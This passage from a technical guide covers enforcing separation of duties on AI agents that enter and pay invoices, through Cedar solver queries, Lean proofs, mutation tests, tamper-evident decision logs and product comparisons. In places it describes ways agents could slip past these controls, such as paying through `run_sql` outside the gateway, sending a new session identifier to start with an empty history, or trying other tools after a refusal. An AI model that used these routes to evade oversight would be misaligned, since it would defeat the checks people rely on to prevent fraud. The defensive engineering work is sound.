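2. The company's data becomes a set of unknown functions. One takes an invoice and returns its `entered_by` value, if it has one, and another takes a person and returns their groups. The solver may choose any functions, so they cover every database that fits the schema.
3. Each rule becomes a formula that comes out as true, false or an error.
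4. A combined formula is true when at least one `permit` rule is true and no `forbid` rule is.

The department adds the situation that R1 should prevent. The question is then whether there is any request in which the engine allows `release_payment` and the invoice's `entered_by` equals the responsible person. For the Cedar version of R1 that checks for a missing field, the constraints are:

```text
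accounts_payable is one of p's groups          (the permit rule is true)
i has entered_by, and entered_by(i) ≠ p        (R1 does not forbid it)
i has entered_by, and entered_by(i) = p        (p entered the invoice)
```

The last two lines contradict each other, so the solver finds the constraints unsatisfiable. This means that with any database that fits the schema, nobody can pay an invoice that lists them as the person who entered it.

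If someone deletes the `forbid` rule, the middle line disappears and the solver can satisfy the other two. It returns a counterexample, shown here with readable names:

```text
principal   User::"dana", in Group::"accounts_payable"
action      Action::"release_payment"
resource    Invoice::"INV-7", with entered_by: User::"dana"
```

Cedar's documentation calls the matching query "disjoint". It takes two sets of rules and returns a request that both allow, or nothing if there is none. The department puts its real rules in one file and, in the other, a rule that permits exactly what R1 forbids:

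```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"release_payment", resource)
when { resource has entered_by && resource.entered_by == principal };
```

This rule is only for the query and must never go into the live system. Sample code from Cedar (2025) runs a counterexample through the ordinary Cedar engine to confirm the decision. The department could keep each counterexample as a permanent test.

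A specific query can also find mistakes that AgentCore's general checks miss. The faulty translation of R3 accepted approval from anyone except the person releasing the payment. If the department asks the solver for an allowed payment above 10,000 euros where the same person entered and approved the invoice, it can return the case where Dana does both and Omar releases the money. AWS describes checks for conflicting, redundant and overly broad rules, but not for separation of duty, so the department has to write this query itself.

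### Results that mislead

The R1 query also succeeds if the rules allow no payments at all. For example, a colleague might add a `forbid` rule that blocks every payment, so nobody could pay V-12. The department should therefore also run the "always denies" query and expect it to fail, with a counterexample such as Omar paying an invoice that Dana entered.

An equivalence query checks whether two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), an unsatisfiable result guarantees that they do. This is useful when someone reorganizes working rules. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three that together look equivalent. The comparison shows that the new set is stricter, because a separate `forbid` rule for private files now stops owners from viewing their own private photos.

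A wrong schema can make an unsafe rule look safe. If the schema declares `entered_by` as required, the solver checks only invoices that have it, so it verifies even the short version of R1, which has no check for a missing field. An invoice without the field could still reach the engine, and Dana could then pay it. If the schema marks the field as optional, Cedar's type checker rejects the short version before the solver runs.

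Each run of the command-line tool covers one type of principal, one action and one type of resource, according to Cedar's source code for version 4.11.1. If agents can also make payments under their own identities, checking those payments requires a separate run. The tool ignores policy templates, which are rules with blanks for a person or resource, and prints only a warning. If all payment permissions were in templates and the `forbid` rule was missing, the R1 query would still succeed because the tool would find no rule that permits a payment.

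The tool also appears to exit with a success code even when it prints "DOES NOT HOLD". An automated release process that checks only the exit code would then publish rules that failed the query.

### What the Lean proofs guarantee

A mistake in the translation could make the solver answer the wrong question. AWS therefore wrote the translator in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs step by step. In 2024, *Cedar* reported a proof on paper, with the Lean version still under way. Torlak's Lean proofs cover the full language and establish two properties, provided that the solver itself is correct:

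- **Soundness:** if the constraints are unsatisfiable, no valid request and data break the property.
- **Completeness:** if the constraints are satisfiable, the counterexample is a real one that breaks the property.

Groups make completeness difficult. In real data, two groups cannot each belong to the other, but a solver without this constraint could return such a cycle as a counterexample. Ruling out cycles among all possible groups can make the solver time out, so the translator rules them out only among the people and objects that the rules can reach. A separate program then removes any other cycles from the solver's answer and turns it into an ordinary request with a finite set of data.

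The proofs took 505 hours and nearly 22,000 lines. Torlak reports that they revealed subtle bugs in how the translator simplified formulas and handled errors. On eight sample applications, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve, so the department could run its queries every time someone changes a rule.

The guarantee also has gaps outside the rules. Nobody has proved the solver correct. AWS's production service uses a Rust translation of the Lean code, and AWS tests the two against each other daily with random inputs instead of proving that they agree. AWS writes that the proof ensures that results "exactly match" behaviour in production, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Random testing had found nearly two dozen bugs in Cedar's Rust code by 2024, which shows that testing is useful and that the running code can differ from the model.

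Cedar's theorems also assume that the data includes a record for every person and object it mentions. Torlak explains that almost any useful property could fail without this assumption. If the gateway sends a payment request for INV-7 but leaves out the invoice record, the proof does not apply. The longer version of R1 still refuses the payment, but the short version does not.

### Three different claims

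"The rules separate duties" can mean at least three things, and the solver's result on R1 establishes only one of them.

| Claim | Holds for R1 in the example? | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| No single request breaks the rule, judged by the data supplied | Yes | The SMT query |
| No person is permitted both steps | No, Dana may enter and pay invoices | A check of everyone's permissions |
| No sequence of calls breaks the rule | Only if the records are right | An argument about the whole system |

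The claim about permissions is static separation of duty, as in an ERP system's can-do report. The "disjoint" query can't check it directly, because a single request contains either `enter_invoice` or `release_payment`, never both. The solver also treats group membership as unknown, so it could return an imaginary employee who belongs to two groups even if no real employee does. The department therefore has to check each real employee's permissions.

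Even a ban on holding both permissions at once would not be enough if permissions can change. Suppose that on Monday Dana can enter invoices but not pay them, and on Wednesday an administrator moves her to the payment team, where she can pay invoices but not enter them. She never holds both permissions at once, but on Thursday she could pay an invoice she entered on Monday.

The claim about sequences can also fail even though each request passes. If Omar corrects INV-7 and B1 asks to pay it before the record includes his name, R1 allows the payment. This is consistent with the solver's result because the record did not name Omar. But he has both entered and paid the invoice.

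### The argument from one call to the next

To rule out every sequence, the department can use induction, which means showing that the system starts in a safe state and that no call can make it unsafe. Let E(i) be the people who actually entered or corrected invoice i, R(i) the people its record names, and P(i) the people who released its payment. Two statements must hold for every invoice after every call:

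E(i) ⊆ R(i) (the record names everyone who entered the invoice)

E(i) ∩ P(i) = ∅ (nobody both entered the invoice and released its payment)

At the start there are no invoices, so both statements hold. Now assume that they hold after some number of calls, and consider the next one, made for person p:

- **`enter_invoice` on i:** The program must save the entry and p's name together, so that the record stays complete. It must also refuse the entry if p has already paid i.
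- **`release_payment` on i:** The solver has shown that the engine refuses the payment if R(i) contains p. Because the record names everyone who entered the invoice, an allowed payment must come from someone who did not.
- **Any other call:** It must not change who entered or paid the invoice, or what the record contains.

Both statements therefore hold after the next call too, and so after any number of calls.

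The Cedar rule, R1, checks only `release_payment`, so Dana could still pay an invoice that Omar entered and then correct it herself. The simplest fix is to make an invoice read-only once someone has started to pay it. If the department lets a second person correct an invoice before then, `entered_by` must hold a set of names, and the rule must check all of them.

The solver's result supports only the step for `release_payment`. The other steps depend on the invoice program, the database and the credentials of everyone who can reach them:

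| Assumption | What has to ensure it |
|---|---|
| p is the person really responsible for the agent | Verified tokens and a correct register of agents |
| The record names everyone who entered the invoice | The invoice program, saving the entry and the name in one transaction |
| Nothing relevant changes between the check and the payment | Locks and reservations |
| Nobody can pay or change the record by another route | Complete mediation |

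The argument applies to calls made one at a time, so it also requires locks that make simultaneous calls behave as if they ran in sequence. The locks must cover corrections to an invoice as well as payments.

Cedar's analysis can't supply these steps because Cedar rules can't change data. An engineer could write a model of how each tool changes the records and have an SMT solver check the induction on that model. The result would still depend on how closely the model matched the real programs, including what they do after a crash.

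### Testing the rules by breaking them

A proof covers every input to a model of the system, while a test runs the real system on one input. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar verifier for CEL, another rule language, and gives the example of an engineer who assumes that every network port is either at most 80 or above 1024. Tests with ports 22 and 8080 would pass, but the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample. However, a verifier for the rules would not detect a gateway that ignored denials, whereas a test payment could.

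Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tester makes small changes to the rules and counts a change as caught if at least one test then fails. Suppose the department has three tests of R1, each with a 6,000-euro invoice. They check that Dana cannot pay an invoice she entered, that Omar can pay that invoice, and that nobody can pay an invoice with no record of who entered it.

| Change to R1 in Cedar | Dana's own invoice | Omar pays Dana's invoice | No recorded enterer |
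|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | Caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Replace `!=` with `==` | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Delete the check for a missing field | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |

Without the last test, someone could delete the check for a missing field and every test would still pass.

The amount also matters, because if the first test used INV-7 without an approval, R3 would block the 48,000-euro payment and the test would pass even with R1 deleted. Cedar returns the names of the rules that caused a denial, so the test should confirm that R1 was one of them.

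*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) reports a mutation test on a Linux version of the gate that decides which commands an agent may run. The tests caught 46 of 50 deliberately altered gates. In an earlier round, the tests compared only the gates' decisions and missed six changes that affected the stated reason but not the decision. Checking the reasons as well caught five of the six.

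Three of the four surviving changes revealed gaps in the tests:

- One concerned `su`, a command for acting as another user, and the list of privileged tools.
- One changed which folder rule applied when two rules matched, and no test had a case where the choice mattered.
- One changed how the gate resolved file paths, and no test declared a path that passed through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location.

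In the fourth, the altered gate ignored that a wildcard in a command had matched several files, and whether a test detected this depended on which files existed on the test machine. Deleting one decoy file raised the score to 94 percent.

The finance department's tests could easily have similar gaps. They might never include `import_invoices`, a payment covered by both R1 and the exception for Dana's branch, or a helper such as A3 that leads back to Dana. A test of R2 might also pass only because an earlier test left an edit of V-12 in the database, so each test should start from a known action history.

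The 92 percent score is weak evidence of how many real faults the tests would catch, since it depends on which 50 changes Jing chose. Jing also wrote both the gate and the tests, and acknowledges that they may share a blind spot. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and its gate checks commands, not payments. The four changes the tests missed are more useful than the score because each shows a kind of case the tests lacked.

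Jing also checked what happened on the machine after each decision. With the gate off, 25 of the 65 test scripts had effects that the gate should prevent. With the gate on, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. But each script ran separately, so the experiment did not test timing. For R1, the department should also have A1 correct an invoice and A2 pay it at the same moment, both for Dana, repeat this many times, and search the records for any invoice that Dana both entered and paid.

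## Decision logs and policy versions as audit evidence

The department's own tests show how R1 behaves on the day someone runs them. An outside auditor has to judge whether it worked over a longer period, often months after the payments went out. By then, most of the evidence is in the record of rule changes and the decision log, which lists each authorization request, its result and the policy version that produced it.

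### What an auditor must establish

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2201*, a 2007 standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The standard predates today's AI agents, and the amendments due on 15 December 2026 leave its rules on testing controls unchanged.

The standard distinguishes a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect material errors and fraud when people operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works that way in practice. The faulty version of R3 that let Dana approve her own invoice had a design flaw. A correct R1 that someone left in AgentCore's test mode, `LOG_ONLY`, would fail in operation.

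How long R1 must have worked depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. An opinion on the company's controls applies to a single date, and evidence from part of the year can support it. If the auditor also wants to rely on R1 to check individual payments less, R1 must have worked throughout the period of reliance.

The auditor also needs to know that the log is complete, because a sample of 40 payments from the log cannot include a payment that was never logged.

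The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they normally give, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control independently. Asking staff is never enough alone. A year without known fraud doesn't prove that R1 worked. If R1 was off for a week, the auditor has to consider what could have gone through, even if nobody exploited the gap.

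Because R1 is an automated control, the auditor may rely on an earlier test of it without repeating the test every year, provided the company controls program changes well and the auditor confirms that R1 hasn't changed since. But the PCAOB warns that an automated control can depend on tables and on assumptions about the data. R1 depends on the register of agents. R3 would fail if the department began to accept invoices in pounds and the engine compared only the numbers, ignoring the currency, because 9,900 pounds is worth more than 10,000 euros.

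### A record of the denied payment

When A2 tried to pay INV-7 for Dana on Thursday, the enforcement point could have saved this record:

```json
{
  "sequence": 2041,
  "decision_id": "dec-7f3a",
  "time": "2026-10-08T09:12:04Z",
  "request": {
    "tool": "release_payment",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "INV-7" }
  },
  "agent": "A2",
  "responsible_person": "dana",
  "facts": {
    "amount_eur": 48000,
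    "vendor": "V-12",
    "entered_by": ["dana"],
    "own_vendor_edits_30_days": [],
    "history_read_up_to": 5120
  },
  "decision": "deny",
  "deciding_rules": ["R1", "R3"],
  "policy_version": "payments-37",
  "approval_ref": null,
  "outcome": "blocked"
}
```

The empty list of edits means the lookup succeeded and found no edits. The number 5120 identifies the last entry in the action history when the engine made its decision. R3 appears beside R1 because nobody had approved the payment.

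The outcome of an allowed payment is still unknown when the engine decides. The enforcement point should add the outcome later as a second record with the same `decision_id`, so that nobody needs permission to edit an existing record.

The table compares this record with the fields in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* and with a log entry for a refused AgentCore call from Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*.

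| Part of the record | OPA decision log | AgentCore entry |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `input` | Request and trace identifiers only |
| Agent and responsible person | Only if the caller puts them in `input` | Absent |
| History facts | `input`, or saved results of outside lookups | Absent |
| Decision | `result` | An error message |
| Deciding rule | `ids`, if the rules have identifiers | A short reason in the message |
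| Policy version | `revision` of the bundle | Absent |
| Approval reference | Only if the caller puts it in `input` | Absent |
| Outcome of the call | Absent | "Tool Execution Denied" |

OPA's `requested_by` field holds the network address of the program that queried OPA, not the name of the responsible person. The `ids` field lists only rules that succeeded. In the Rego version of R1, Dana's payment fails because a condition inside `allow` is false, so `ids` would apparently not identify R1. A separate `deny` rule with its own identifier would appear in the log, and the department can keep the `allow` rule as protection against missing facts.

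AgentCore's trace identifier links the log entry to spans, which record the individual steps in a request and may contain more detail. AWS says that every enforcement decision is logged, but its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists only metrics and spans as the default data for policies, and viewing them requires a one-time setup. AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* states that 1 percent of spans are indexed as trace summaries by default, so the summaries cannot serve as a full list of payments. The department should write its own record at the enforcement point and use AgentCore's data as a cross-check.

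### Replaying an old decision

An auditor can repeat the control by sending an old request through the engine again. The result depends on more than the request:

decision = engine(policy version, request, facts, time)

Suppose B1 paid INV-7 for Omar on 8 October, after Ines approved it, and Omar edited V-12 on 20 November. R2 allowed both because they were more than 30 days apart. In January, an auditor replays the payment with the old rules and the clock set to 8 October, but takes the date of Omar's last edit from the current database. That date is 20 November, later than the payment, and the Cedar version of R2 refuses the payment. The original decision was correct, and the replay is wrong because it uses data that didn't exist on 8 October.

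The department therefore has to save the facts as well as the rules. OPA's log contains the `input` document but not the `data` document, where the Rego version of R1 reads the action history. The log identifies the policy bundle, but the department can replay a decision only if it still has that bundle and the data that went with it. A history bundle that changed every five minutes would produce 288 versions a day, so it is much simpler to put the few relevant facts in `input`, which OPA already logs.

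If a rule fetches facts during evaluation, OPA can save the answers in the `nd_builtin_cache` field for debugging and replay. But according to the Open Policy Agent documentation, OPA drops this field when a log event would otherwise be too large to upload. The decision then remains in the log without the facts needed to repeat it.

A successful replay confirms that the engine applied the rules correctly to the saved facts, but those facts may have been wrong. If the engine allowed a payment because its copy of the history was seven minutes old, the replay would allow it again. The auditor should therefore also compare a sample of the saved facts with the vendor and invoice systems' records for the time of the decision.

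### Detecting changes to the log

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AU-9 requires organizations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. According to NIST, a minor release in August 2025 changed neither AU-9 nor AC-5, the control on separation of duties.

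A hash chain makes changes detectable. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a firewall for tool calls that uses one. Each record's digest also covers the digest of the record before it:

h(n) = SHA-256(record n, h(n − 1))

If an administrator changed "dana" to "omar" in record 2041, the record's digest would no longer match the one included in record 2042. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could recalculate every later digest, so AEGIS also signs each record with a private key. NIST also suggests signed digests, because an auditor can check them with a public key that cannot create new signatures.

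Three weaknesses remain. Anyone who obtains the private key can build a new chain. Deleting the most recent records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. A gateway that writes a false record will still sign it. Yuan and colleagues assume that the gateway is trustworthy, and their tests measured blocked attacks, false alarms and delay but did not include attempts to alter the log.

The department can send the latest sequence number and digest to its auditor every day, which would expose later deletions and rewrites. AU-9's optional measures include storing the log on a separate system, using write-once media, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. Under AC-5, the people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions, so anyone who can change R1 should have no control over its log.

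### Finding payments that bypassed the check

An intact hash chain can still omit payments. Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS does not cover calls made outside the client software it monitors. If A2 added a payment through `run_sql`, the gateway would not record it.

To find such payments, the department has to start from the money. Each night it can compare the payments that left the bank with the allowed calls in the decision log, using the call identifier that the payment system stores:

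```sql
SELECT p.id, p.invoice_id, p.amount
FROM bank_payments p
LEFT JOIN decisions d
  ON  d.call_id    = p.call_id
  AND d.invoice_id = p.invoice_id
  AND d.amount     = p.amount
  AND d.account    = p.account
  AND d.decision   = 'allow'
WHERE d.call_id IS NULL;
```

This query lists every payment without a matching permission. It assumes that an earlier step has joined the bank's statement to the stored identifiers. Any bank line that could not be joined belongs on the list too. The amount and account should come from the bank, since someone who could write to the payment database could make its records look right.

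| Finding | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Payment without an allowed call | A bypass, a payment through a web form, or a lost log record |
| Allowed call without a payment | A failed call, a payment still in the queue, or a deleted payment record |
| Matching identifier but different amount or account | A change after the decision |
| Two payments with one identifier | A faulty retry, or someone copying an old identifier |

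The query above would miss the last case because both payments match the same decision, so the department needs a separate search for repeated identifiers. Reconciliation would also expose payments whose log records were lost during simultaneous writes, the fault Jing found in a shared ledger file. A blocked call leaves no payment to reconcile, but gaps in the sequence numbers can reveal a missing denial.

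The PCAOB mentions a similar comparison, between output reports and source documents, as one way to test controls over a service provider. If AWS runs the gateway, the auditor may also use a report by AWS's own auditor. That report must include tests of whether the controls operated, and its conclusions may depend on the customer doing its part, such as switching enforcement on.

### Redaction, dropped records and retention

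Decision logs contain names, bank details and sometimes text from invoices. OPA can remove or replace fields before it uploads a record, and it lists the affected fields under `erased` or `masked`. An auditor can then tell that a value is missing, but cannot replay a decision that depended on it.

Consistent pseudonyms avoid this problem for R1. If the log replaces Dana with P17 both as the responsible person and in `entered_by`, the two values still match and R1 still refuses the payment. The staff list used for the replay needs the same pseudonyms. The department should store the key that links P17 to Dana separately, where fewer people can read it. It should also redact before computing the hash chain, because removing a name afterwards would break the chain.

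Open Policy Agent (OPA) can also drop whole records. One of its examples discards the record of every allowed request, which saves space in a busy messaging system. For payments, this would discard the records that reconciliation needs. OPA also has an optional limit on records per second and drops any above it, so the department should leave that limit off for `release_payment`.

NIST leaves the retention period to each organization, which should keep records until it no longer needs them for legal, audit or operational purposes. R2 needs only 30 days of history, but an auditor may ask about a payment more than a year later. The department must keep the old rules, the engine version that ran them and the public keys for as long as it keeps the log. If it converts old records to a newer format, it should keep the originals, because the converted copies will have different digests.

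### Changing the rules

Someone who can change R1 alone can get around it alone. Dana could add an exception for herself, pay INV-7 and restore the old rule, and every decision would be correct under the policy in force at the time. A rule change is therefore a sensitive process with duties of its own to separate:

1. One person writes the change and explains the reason.
2. The department runs its tests and solver queries on the new version.
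3. A different person, who doesn't enter or pay invoices, approves the exact text. The approval covers a digest of the files.
4. A release program publishes the approved files. Neither the author nor the approver can publish by other means.
5. The engine records the new version with every decision, and the auditor checks that each version in the log has an approval.

The same procedure has to cover settings outside the rule's text:

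| Change | Effect | Visible in the text of R1? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the check for a missing `entered_by` | R1 allows some payments it should refuse | Yes |
| Switch R1 to `LOG_ONLY` | R1 stops blocking payments | No |
| Switch the whole engine to `LOG_ONLY` | No rule blocks anything | No |
| Register A2 under Omar | R1 compares the wrong person | No |
| Drop allowed payments from the log | R1 works, but the evidence is gone | No |

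AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* shows that the second change is easy to overlook. The rule keeps its name, identifier and definition, and in AWS's sample listing a rule in test mode still has the status "ACTIVE". The rule's mode is in a separate field, `enforcementMode`. The auditor also needs the engine's mode, which is part of the gateway's configuration, and the date of every change to either mode.

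Those dates are approximate. AWS says a change takes effect within a few seconds, so a payment during that time could fall under either version. A record of the version the engine used is better evidence than a timestamp on the change.

When the department wants to tighten a rule, it can run the new rule in test mode, where AgentCore counts how many real requests it would have decided differently. AWS treats a count that stays at zero as a sign that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. A rule that can never match also produces a count of zero, so the approver should see the rule catch at least one forbidden test payment.

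Agents should not have permission to change rules, the register or the log settings. An agent may draft a new rule, but the person who submits the draft counts as its author, and someone else has to approve it in person.

The one exception is for emergencies, when a single person should be able to stop all payments at once, since the harm from stopping them is usually just a delay. Restarting payments or loosening any rule should still require two people.

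## What shipping products enforce

The finance department could build all of these controls itself, but it would probably start with a product. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore can stop a tool call before it runs, and SAP Access Control comes with a library of conflicting duties. Neither enforces R1 to R3 without further work, because AgentCore has no long-term record of what each person did and SAP Access Control checks permissions instead of calls.

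AWS released AgentCore's policy engine in preview on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025). The general release followed in March 2026, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) lists 13 regions. By August 2026, AWS had added temporal policies, rules that depend on earlier calls in a session. The documentation for temporal policies has no preview label and lists 16 regions. AWS Greenlight, which drafts and checks rules for agents, has been in preview since 1 December 2026.

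The table compares these two with Open Policy Agent (OPA), which a company can put behind its own gateway, and with SAP Access Control. "Unclear" means that reports of Greenlight's launch don't settle the question.

| Question | AgentCore Policy | Greenlight | OPA | SAP Access Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it check every call? | Every call through its gateway | Every tool call, where deployed | Every call that an enforcement point sends it | No, it checks people's permissions |
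| Can rules read arguments? | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the request includes them | No |
| Can rules read earlier calls? | Yes, for up to 24 hours | Unclear | Yes, if another component supplies them | Only in alerts sent afterwards |
| Across sessions and agents? | Only agents that share a login and a session | Multi-agent support planned | Yes, if another component supplies the history | Alerts cover all of a user's transactions |
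| Can a rule name a conflicting pair? | Yes, with one rule for each order | Unclear | Yes, in code the customer writes | Yes, built in |
| Does it require a different person as approver? | Not built in | Unclear | Only if the customer writes that rule | Not part of a risk rule |

Microsoft's Agent Framework doesn't fit these questions well, because its two standard labels can't distinguish Dana's text from Omar's.

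### R1 in AgentCore

Temporal policies use Dogwood, a separate open-source language from AWS that also accepts ordinary Cedar rules. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that the gateway records up to three kinds of event for a tool: a request, a response when the tool succeeds, and an error when a rule denies the call or the tool fails. A rule can then search for an earlier event and compare its fields with the current call. A version of R1, adapted from AWS's examples, would be:

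```text
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___release_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/finance"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
  AgentCore::Action::"Payments___enter_invoice"::request{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id
  }
};
```

The rule refuses a payment if the session contains a request from the past 24 hours to enter the same invoice. The gateway keeps a separate history for each verified caller, so the rule doesn't need to compare people. If A1 and A2 both sign in for Dana and send the same session identifier, the rule should find A1's entry when A2 requests payment, and refuse the payment. B1 signs in for Omar, so its history doesn't include Dana's entry and the rule allows the payment.

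The shared identifier is the weak point. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, which would give A1 and A2 separate histories even though both act for Dana. For limits that should cover several conversations, AWS describes using one stable identifier per user. The department would need that option. A program outside the agents would also have to set the identifier, because otherwise A2 could send a new one and start with an empty history.

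AgentCore handles helper agents better. If A1 runs on AgentCore's hosting service, Runtime, and starts A3 there, a signed token carries Dana's identity and the session identifier from one step to the next, so A3's calls go into the same history. This works only within one AWS account and region. If a request passes through the company's own servers, the company has to write code that forwards the token.

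The temporal rule covers only the past 24 hours, so on Thursday it doesn't cover Monday's entry of INV-7. The department therefore also needs the interceptor that supplies `entered_by` to an ordinary Cedar rule. The temporal rule is at best a backup check for invoices that someone enters and tries to pay on the same day.

AWS also gives an example rule that blocks transfers for three minutes after a denied call in the same session. This could slow an agent that reacts to a refusal by trying other tools. But the gateway records both denials and tool failures as errors, so a badly formatted date could trigger the same block.

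### R2 and the 24-hour limit

AgentCore looks well suited to enforcing R2, because AWS's documentation includes an example of two mutually exclusive actions. The example uses two `forbid` rules, one for each order in which the actions could occur. For R2, one rule would block a payment after an edit to the vendor record, and the other would block an edit after a payment.

The department would have to solve two problems first. `edit_vendor` takes a vendor number, but `release_payment` takes only an invoice number, so the rule can't match the two calls by vendor. An interceptor could look up V-12 and add it to the payment request, if the payment tool declares a field for it. The harder problem is that R2 covers 30 days, while a temporal condition can cover only 24 hours. If Dana changes V-12's bank account on Monday morning, the edit is outside that window by Tuesday afternoon.

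R2 therefore still depends on the department's own action history. AgentCore can compare the dates from that history with today's date in an ordinary rule, but it doesn't collect them.

Simultaneous calls are another risk. InfoQ (2026) warns that agents issue tool calls in parallel and that a rule which "reads correctly in sequence can fail under concurrency." AWS's example looks for earlier requests rather than responses because an edit that is still running has no response yet. If the gateway records each request before it decides the next one in that session, the rule can block a conflicting request while the first call is still running. The department should test this by repeatedly having A1 and A2 send an edit and a payment at the same moment.

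Temporal rules also give up one of Cedar's main advantages, its automated analysis. According to InfoQ, that analysis doesn't work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. The solver could still check R1 if the rule compares the caller with `entered_by`, but not if the rule searches the session. InfoQ adds that evaluation can take longer as the event log grows.

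A large company could also need more temporal policies than AWS allows. The limit is 25 per engine, with at most three temporal operators in each. R1 and R2 need three policies. Saviynt's library for SAP has more than 240 risks, too many for each to have its own temporal policy on a single engine.

### R3 and the meaning of an approval

HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, lists human approval for high-value actions as one use of temporal policies. In an example from AWS's documentation, the engine permits a sale of shares only if an approval within the past hour covered the same stock and number of shares. If an agent got approval to sell 100 shares and then tried to sell 1,000, the engine would refuse.

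For INV-7, the rule should match the invoice, the amount and the bank account. The gateway keeps callers' sessions separate, which helps with R1. But if Ines signs in and approves the payment through the gateway, the gateway records her call in her own session, and a rule that checks Omar's session won't find it.

B1 therefore has to fetch the approval itself. The department could add a tool called `get_approval`, which B1 calls with the invoice number. The tool contacts an approval service, where Ines has signed in separately, and returns `approved: true` if she has approved the payment. The result is then in Omar's history, where the rule can find it:

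```text
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___release_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/finance"
)
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"Payments___release_payment"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id
  }
  since within 4h
  AgentCore::Action::"Approvals___get_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
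    input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The condition holds if `get_approval` returned a positive answer in the past four hours and no payment of this invoice has completed since then. The condition leaves out the amount and the account to keep the example short. Payments up to 10,000 euros need a separate `permit` rule. The department must also remove any general rule that lets finance staff pay, because that rule would permit the payment of INV-7 without an approval.

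The rule follows AWS's example of an approval that works once, which has three gaps when the action is a payment:

- B1 can call `get_approval` again after the first payment. If the service still answers "approved", the rule permits a second payment. The service has to mark each approval as used.
- Two payments sent together may both pass, because neither has completed when the engine checks the other.
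- If the payment tool sends the money and then times out, the gateway may never record a successful response. The approval would then still look unused.

The rule also can't identify who approved the payment. In AWS's example, the "approval" is a balance lookup by the agent itself, which shows how the rule works but involves no second person. Another example requires two earlier events before an action, but AWS notes that the engine counts events and cannot require them to come from different callers. The approval service must therefore check that Ines is not Omar, Dana or anyone else who took part.

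| Rule | What AgentCore provides | What the department must add |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A comparison of the caller with a field in the request, and a search of the past 24 hours | A trusted lookup of who entered the invoice |
| R2 | A refusal when both actions occur in one session within 24 hours | A 30-day history for each person and vendor, with a lock |
| R3 | A refusal unless an earlier call returned an approval | An approval service that checks independence and allows one use |

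### The same rules in SAP Access Control

SAP Access Control's risk rules can define the conflicting permission pairs behind R1 and R2, but they flag Dana for holding both permissions, not for using both on INV-7.

To stop a call, the department would have to add the lookup table of tools, the action history and an enforcement point. R3 doesn't fit the format because a risk contains only functions and permissions, while R3 depends on an amount and on one particular approval.

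SAP's library or Saviynt's could supply the list of pairs, and AgentCore could block the calls. The department would still have to build the history that connects the library to AgentCore.

### Greenlight

AWS announced Greenlight at its annual conference, an event that Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, covered on 1 December. It takes over much of the work of writing rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the process:

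1. A team selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
2. A language model drafts rules from them.
3. Automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic instead of test cases, looks for rules that conflict and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach.
4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and decides whether to accept it.
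5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.

The rules run outside the agent's program. Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations unless the team allows it. After deployment, the team can give Greenlight records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for review.

For separation of duty, the main question is whether a Greenlight rule can depend on an earlier call, and the launch reports don't answer it. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight looks for combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended. This analysis of the rules before deployment could warn the department that A2 can both enter and pay invoices, but stopping Thursday's payment requires a record of Monday's entry.

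AgentCore's gateway accepts temporal policies, so Greenlight could in principle produce them. But it may not, because Cedar's analysis tools can't handle temporal conditions and AWS markets Greenlight on its proofs. Support for systems with several agents is only planned, so the department shouldn't assume that Greenlight connects A1 with A2. Until AWS documents this, it is safer to give Greenlight a version of R1 that depends only on the current request, with `entered_by` included.

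AWS's claims for Greenlight go further than its own explanation of the proofs. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claims mathematical proof that agents can neither misread a rule nor get around it. In a Czech report, Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice of AWS explains that a proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer specified and modelled. He also calls Greenlight just one tool among several.

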